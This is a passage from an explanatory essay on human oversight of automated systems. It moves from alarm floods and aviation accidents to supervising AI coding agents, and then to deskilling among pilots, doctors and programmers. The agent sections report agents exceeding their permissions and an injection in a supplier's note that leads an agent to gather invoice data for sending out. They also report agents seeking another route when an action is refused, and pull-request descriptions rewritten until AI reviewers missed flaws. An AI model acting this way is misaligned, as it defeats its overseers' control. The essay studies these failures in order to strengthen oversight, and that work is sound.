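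It also matters whether operators can trust an alarm when it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a steering task while an imperfect alert watched for approaching aircraft. In one experiment the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and in another it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots in the second experiment were less ready to act on an alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. A likely reason is that they could trust the alert's silence and didn't need to watch the traffic display.

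Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. But more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, so about 72% of the alerts were real even at the second setting. The result is weak evidence about a system in which 9% of the alerts are real.

Graded alarms show how likely or serious a problem is. In the example above, a red alarm could use the strictest threshold and an amber one the 1% threshold. Red alarms would be real 89% of the time and amber ones less than 2% of the time, but the amber alarms would include 17 of the 100 faults. An operator could respond to red alarms at once and check amber ones when there was time, but an operator who was always busy would never check them. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from three levels over two. In their first experiment, the extra level seemed to speed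 up responses when steering was easy and slow them down when it was hard, whereas an earlier study by Sorkin and colleagues had found graded alarms useful under high workload.

### Alarm floods

One fault can set off hundreds of alarms, all of them correct. On 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the upset that followed, a vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid in until the vessel overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which were not built to carry liquid. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

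The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Of the roughly 2,000 alarms in the control system, 87% were marked high priority, so the priorities did little to help operators decide which to read first. The screens also gave no overview of the process. The regulator recommended that overviews compare the material going in and out, which would have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving. It also faulted how the company managed changes to the plant, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

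British industry guidance, EEMUA 191, treats fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes of an upset as manageable. To get near that, engineers can remove alarms that require no action, group those with a common cause and suppress those that follow automatically from another. If a pump stops, for instance, the operator doesn't need a separate low-flow alarm for every pipe it feeds. But one of those pipes may also have burst, and suppressing its alarm could hide this, so suppressed alarms should stay available on a list, in the order they began.

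Ranking alone can make messages harder to read. On flight 447, the software continually reordered the messages by priority, so they replaced one another quickly while the copilot was trying to read them. A message should stay in place while someone is reading it, and new ones can appear beside it.

### Handing control back

People who have stopped following a situation need much more time to understand it again than to grab the controls. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short traffic videos and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Viewers could learn where the other cars were in roughly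 7 to 12 seconds, but they needed 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' speeds.

These figures are for ordinary roads and don't transfer to a refinery or a cockpit. Designers should measure the time for their own system and plan for the slow people, because an average of six seconds can include people who need 20. The automation should also alert the operator before it reaches its limit. In the tank example, the controller could have done this when the valve was 60% open, four hours before it reached that limit.

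If the machine can't keep running safely while the operator looks for the fault, the display has to shorten the search. It should show the cause first, then what the machine has stopped doing, which readings are still reliable, and what to do immediately. On flight 447, such a display might have given the pilots a single message: airspeed unreliable, stall protection off, and the pitch and thrust to hold. The BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning of this kind.

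A person who arrives late also needs the recent history. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the plane was at 35,000 feet, close to the height at which he had left it, but falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The copilots said they had lost control and tried everything, and could not explain how it had happened. A graph of the last two minutes would have shown him the climb, the raised nose and the start of the fall. The plane crashed less than three minutes after he returned. The BEA thought that by about 20 seconds after his return, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered it.

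## Supervising AI agents that act and write code

A programmer who supervises an AI agent may need to catch up on a whole afternoon of its work, whereas the captain of flight 447 had to catch up on two minutes of events. In a single task the agent may read files, run commands, edit code and send messages, and it can produce more in an hour than a person can read in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which their agents exceeded their permissions.

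Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile a company's invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Partway through, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks fine. Only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem, and that information is several steps back in the log.

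### What people do with approval requests

The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they can see many of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

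Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. It replaced one ordinary request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with that check. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and they would probably take more care with their own company's database. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same.

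Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a similarly brief prompt. However, they made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. We would expect this gap between the two studies if people miss more problems when problems are rare.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to allow certain commands, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. For example, a rule that allows every Python program lets the agent do anything a Python program can do.

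*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports aren't enough to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions that ended without damage.

People use automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes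 wrong. That may be right, but the figures don't show how many problems these users missed.

Past approvals don't reliably show what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from such approvals what to allow in future could permanently allow an action that someone approved only because they were tired that day.

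### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

A developer who lets an agent work alone can still check its code afterwards. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in ten months, by which time about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

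The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human review shares to the growth in volume gives these rough figures:

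| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Even so, the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they become more lenient, or software starts approving changes, bad code gets merged along with good code. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the code is in use. But someone has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted, and code that is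 merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations. AI reviewers may now catch what people used to catch, human reviewers may never have caught much, or faults may be going unnoticed. The company could start to tell these apart by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that nobody read.

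This was a single company that did not limit its spending on AI tools. The evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI were closed without an explicit review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than people's did. Fast merging may therefore reflect smaller or simpler changes more than careless review.

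Some people who build AI systems have largely stopped reading code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. Work on any part those people couldn't explain would stop until they could.

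### Placing the checks in one coding task

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as a single line of text, and a developer asks an agent to split it into street, town and postcode. The agent has to write and test the code, convert 200,000 addresses in the live database and delete the old data. Say this takes 120 actions.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work, by setting limits and planning with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result.

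For the address task, the developer can first ask for a plan. She might notice the agent intends to delete the old addresses on the same day, and tell it to keep them for a month. That takes her a few seconds and makes a serious mistake reversible. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But many of those rejections may only mean the user wanted something different, so the figure doesn't show how often users catch mistakes. The developer also can't assume the agent will stick to the plan she approved.

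Next she limits what the agent can do. She gives it a copy of the code, invented customer records and no password for the live database. These limits protect the customers even when she isn't paying attention, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such isolation works only if someone has configured it correctly. A rule that tells the agent to ask first protects them less because, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out, it leaves every decision to the user while the agent is running.

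Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. When an action is refused, an agent may look for another way to do it, so blocking an outcome, such as customer data leaving the company, is safer than blocking one command that could cause it.

She then requires approval for four actions that are hard to undo: installing outside software, sending the code to the shared repository, converting the live addresses and deleting the old ones. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of about 16 seconds to decide on a brief request and 33 seconds on one that also showed the relevant history. At those speeds, her approvals would take:

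| What she approves | Requests per task | Time per request | Time per task | Time for ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, brief request | 120 | 16 seconds | 32 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Every action, with history | 120 | 33 seconds | 66 minutes | 11 hours |
| Four actions, with history | 4 | 33 seconds | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Four actions, examined closely | 4 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

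The real times would probably be longer, because a few slow decisions add a lot to the total without changing the median, and she needs time to return to her other work after each interruption. Even so, she could spend five minutes on each of the four actions in less time than it would take to click through all 120.

She might leave dangerous actions off the list. But even if she caught only half of the dangerous actions she was asked to approve, she would still catch more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, as long as her list covered more than about 27% of all dangerous actions. Developers seem to prefer this kind of arrangement. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones.

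What the request shows also matters. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests in one of four formats:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% |

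Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format. The developer should therefore see where each new file came from before the agent sends its code to the shared repository, in case one contains real addresses.

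Then she tests the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But if the agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, such as assuming that every address has a postcode. Yet among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 25% for their bug fixes. A better check for this task is to convert a copy of the database, join the three parts of each address back together and compare the result with the original line. This would reveal lost text in any of the 200,000 addresses, but not a town put in the street field.

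Finally, she can read some of the log. If one of the 120 actions was harmful, a random sample of 12 has only a 10% chance of including it, so it makes sense to search first for particular kinds of action, such as using files outside the project. Random sampling is more useful across many tasks. If the agent oversteps in 2% of tasks, reading 50 complete logs gives a 64% chance of finding at least one case. At ten minutes a log, that takes more than eight hours.

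Reviewing an AI assistant's logs can be dull work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study in which eight university tutors reviewed logs of an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. The students had 2,493 interactions with it, too many for the tutors to read as they happened, so each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors found this repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference, and the researchers used that feedback to change the assistant only once.

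The tutors liked two additions to the interface, a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with one another. But if reviewers use the filter to choose interesting cases, their sample no longer shows how often the assistant fails. The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. No interface could settle that, so someone in charge had to decide what counted as a mistake. The study was small and about teaching, but a developer who samples agent logs also needs a clear standard and a way to see that her reports lead to changes.

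### Help from a second model

A second model can read every action without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check from the experiment above. Actions that only read information and edits inside the project, which are easy to undo, go ahead without review. The second model examines nearly everything else. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

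This second model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something dangerous. In an early test it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. The user knows best what she meant, which is a good reason to send unclear cases to her. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

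In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people rarely caught the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. The check let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the errors had been independent, the two percentages would have been about the same, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot as well. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

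Models that review code also share the human weakness of checking reassurances less carefully than alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models real functions with and without security flaws, along with notes presented as the output of a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. In 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations, false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

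Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes were false. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been chance. The models saw one function at a time, in only two programming languages, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a full project.

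An agent's description of its own work can also give false assurance. Liu and Gao cite research by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who rewrote the descriptions attached to pull requests until AI reviewers missed 32 of 33 real security flaws. The developer in the address task could give the reviewing model the code and her original request, but not the agent's summary. If the model then reports that the code handles missing postcodes, she can ask it to point to the line that does so, or she can run the code on an address without one.

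A summary for the human overseer is safer if it is based on recorded actions rather than the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43% to 5%. The statements of combined effect in their experiment with volunteers were always correct, but in real use the monitor would omit the violations it missed, and a reviewer who sampled only its warnings would never find them.

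## Keeping the skill and knowledge that checking requires

A developer who reads an agent's logs has to recognise bad code, a skill she learned by writing code herself. If agents write nearly all the code, she may slowly lose that skill, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A junior colleague who has always worked with agents may never acquire it. The company may also lose its knowledge of how the work is done, as experienced people leave and nobody replaces what they knew.

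Managers can easily miss all three losses, because routine results may improve at the same time. Suppose software gets 5% of benefit claims wrong and its overseers correct 60% of those errors, so 2% of claims end up wrong (ignoring correct decisions that overseers wrongly change). Five years later, a better version gets 3% wrong, but the overseers are out of practice and correct only 40% of the errors. Now 1.8% of claims end up wrong, which looks like progress. Then a change in the law raises the software's error rate to 20%. The overseers now let 12% of claims go out wrong, compared with 8% if they still corrected 60% of the errors.

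### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Skills don't all fade at the same speed. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but the trainees had become much worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained.

Computers do much of the work of flying an airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator. Only two of them ever practised flying by hand without the computer's guidance on how to move the controls. When the pilots flew an arrival this way, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed assigned speeds in 15% of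 cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers also took away the navigation computer, which tracks the plane's position and sets up each new leg of the route. Only one pilot then completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment. Their worst errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. None practised this kind of navigation.

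Next, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, which were working. The other five pilots all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11. When every airspeed reading failed, as on Air France flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

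The pilots were weakest at skills an overseer needs. They could tell that something was wrong, but many couldn't work out what it was in time. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost or show that automation was the cause. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may no longer follow the flight when the computer navigates, but they may just be less attentive people.

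### Do doctors lose the ability to find polyps?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, the software was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived.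 The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, though these are too rare for the study to rule out a moderate fall.

The doctors' workload also rose, from 795 examinations across the centres in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers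 had no data on how long each inspection took.

The patients may have differed too. The records gave no reason for 37% of the examinations, and detection varies with the reason. In a Norwegian trial of similar software, doctors found polyps in about 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and in about 30% of those examined because of symptoms. If the gap was similar in Poland, patients with symptoms would have had to replace check-up patients in about 22 of every 100 examinations to explain the whole decline. That would be a very large change, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline.

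Two other facts make it doubtful that the doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had it, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A loss of unaided skill alone wouldn't explain that drop if the software made up for the loss. The doctors also still did 47% of their examinations without AI during the second period, and people with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a skill within three months while still using it nearly half the time. If AI did cause the decline, a more likely explanation is that the doctors searched less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had such software.

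In one of several letters about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software takes over one part. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

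The Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones:

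| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, same period | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases, though the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a loss of about five percentage points. AI also hadn't improved their results, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, and that any effect may disappear once the software is removed. That would make it a temporary dependence rather than a lasting loss of skill. But most hospitals that buy such software keep it, so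 even a temporary dependence could affect patients whenever the software is off.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. The team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) suggests that doctors with high detection rates may have learned something from the software, though it urges caution. Doctors can also improve over three years for other reasons.

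### Learning with an AI that gives the answer

Experiments on learning can assign people to AI help at random, so they give better evidence of cause, but they usually last only minutes. The experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) took about 13 minutes. Participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout (an effect size of −0.45 standard deviations).

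That difference is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the group whose chatbot could supply the answers. In a second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77% (an effect size of −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to −0.03). People also skipped slightly more problems after losing the chatbot, but that difference could have been due to chance.

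The results depended on how people had used it:

| Group in the second experiment | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the chatbot for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had the chatbot but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |
| Had no chatbot | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the poor results. But the groups had similar scores on the opening test, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers did worse because they were weaker to begin with.

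The experiments show a small short-term harm from missed practice, and perhaps from lower persistence, rather than deskilling, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The unaided group had just done 11 problems by hand, while many of the others had copied answers. The test came immediately after the chatbot was removed, there was no reward for right answers, and Liu and colleagues did not test people again weeks later. The harm could be much larger if people miss that practice every day for years, but a 15-minute study can't measure that.

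Overseers also need to know the particular thing they are checking. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT and 26 who programmed without it. Immediately after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task, so the extra time with the code may explain some of the difference. For an employer the result is much the same either way, because people who use AI to save time will spend less time with the code.

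In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study for Anthropic, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without. Liu and colleagues count the study among the earlier ones with small samples.

Managers can't detect lost skill from work that people do with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help in the middle phase. Their results with AI made them look more capable than they later were without it. When everyone worked unaided afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but the people who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with.

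*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly if they had no link to the leading student competitions, but not if they were on those competitions' team lists. The study's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select the second group. Two programmers who submit equally good work can therefore differ greatly in what they are able to check.

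### When an organisation forgets how its work is done

An organisation can lose a skill even if no employee forgets anything. Suppose everyone in an office can process a claim by hand when it introduces software for the job. If 10% of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the software, after seven years fewer than half of the staff will ever have processed a claim by hand.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm whose software handled fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years in which a company uses it. A machine that costs €60,000 and lasts five years adds €12,000 a year to the company's expenses. If someone enters a life of ten years by mistake, the software will record €6,000 a year without a warning. An accountant who still thinks about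 how long machines last may notice the mistake, but one who only passes on the software's report probably won't.

When a firm replaced its software with a less automated product, its accountants found they could no longer do the work the old software had automated. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, this caused major problems for clients. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

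Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a loop. As people rely more on the software, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, do less to maintain their own knowledge and assess its output less carefully. Their skill erodes, so they have to rely on the software even more. The firm can become complacent in the same way, and workers and managers may not notice. The model is based on a single firm, so it doesn't show how common the loop is or how quickly it develops.

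The researchers accept that people can safely lose skills that technology has made obsolete. Problems arise when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. A firm can test for this cheaply by asking an accountant once a year to calculate the figures for a few assets by hand and explain any difference from the software's results. It should also keep written examples of the manual method, because these will be much harder to produce after the last person who used it has retired.

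### Practice, and what it costs

Practice helps only if it exercises the skill that checking requires. US rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, let pilots fly by sight without passengers after a gap of almost two years, but let them fly by instruments only after a gap of up to six months. The shorter limit reflects how quickly the thinking skills fade. But an airline pilot can meet these limits by flying every week while computers do most of the work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised but did not require airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable.

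When practising manual flying, 11 of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes turned the autopilot off but still followed the computer's instructions for moving the controls. This exercises the hand-eye skills that had held up best. To practise the thinking, a pilot has to navigate without the computer, or at least work out the next step before looking at the computer's answer. Working out the next step first takes almost no extra effort, and airlines already expect pilots to check the computer's calculation of where to begin the descent against a rough one of their own. However, Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can keep up such checks with a system that hardly ever fails.

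Van de Sande's group recommends that doctors have periods of practice with the AI switched off, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote another of the letters. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI did cause their decline, frequent work without it was not enough to prevent that decline.

Such practice may also lead doctors to miss adenomas. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 50 of them. In about four patients a year, she would miss adenomas that she would have found with AI. If the practice prevented a six-point fall in her unaided detection rate, it would make up for those four patients only if she also had to do about 68 other examinations a year without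 AI, for instance because of breakdowns. But if practice also helped her find adenomas that the software misses, a gain of about one point in the other 450 examinations would be enough. Where AI brings no benefit, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, switching it off would not reduce detection.

Practicing on simulators and recorded cases avoids the risk to patients and passengers, but it takes up staff time. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be good enough to maintain cognitive skills, so an airline wouldn't always need a full replica of the cockpit. A hospital could have doctors search recorded colonoscopies without the software's marks, though they wouldn't practice handling the instrument.

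What people practise in the simulator matters too. Seven of Casner's pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn how to respond to those. Bainbridge had argued that training should teach general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

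One such strategy is to find an independent reading, decide which instruments to distrust, and hold a safe state in the meantime. Trainers can have people practice this by changing the fault each time and giving no warning. The altimeter test suggests also teaching people to compare instruments early, since seven of the 11 pilots who compared them still left their altitude. These are reasonable inferences from how pilots failed, but Casner's study didn't test whether such training works.

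### Letting trainees use AI in stages

AI may help beginners learn, which is a reason not to keep it from them altogether. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse after it was removed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. But six is a very small sample, and the doctors may have differed in other ways.

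There is similar evidence from programming. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator scored 61% when they wrote programs without it a day later, and those who had trained without it scored 63%. This comparison left out topics on which a learner had completed less than half of the training.

The kind of help may explain why AI did some harm in the fraction experiments but none here. Software that marks a polyp shows the trainee an example on a screen she is already searching, but she still has to steer the camera and decide what the mark means. A chatbot that gives the answer to a fraction problem leaves the student nothing to do. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which secondary school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Using GPT-4 harmed their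 later unaided work, but a version designed to guide them did less harm.

This suggests giving trainees access to AI in stages. They would first do the work alone until they reach a set standard, then make their own attempt before seeing the AI's comments, and only later let the AI go first. The Norwegian trial fits the first step, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software. None of these studies tested the full sequence or showed where the standard should be.

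The main drawback of having trainees practice without AI is that they work more slowly. If a task takes a trainee 11 minutes alone and six with AI, as one did for the programming students, 200 such tasks without AI take about 17 extra hours. An employer who pays for those hours may lose the trainee to a competitor who didn't, so a firm that cares only about this year's output has little reason to train the people who will have to check its machines in ten years.

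## Giving overseers time, authority and a duty they can meet

An organisation can train its overseers well and still give them no chance to use what they know. If a caseworker has five minutes for each case and has to justify her decision only when she disagrees with the software, she will nearly always agree with it. Poland's job centres worked much like this from 2014 to 2019.

### A profile that clerks almost never changed

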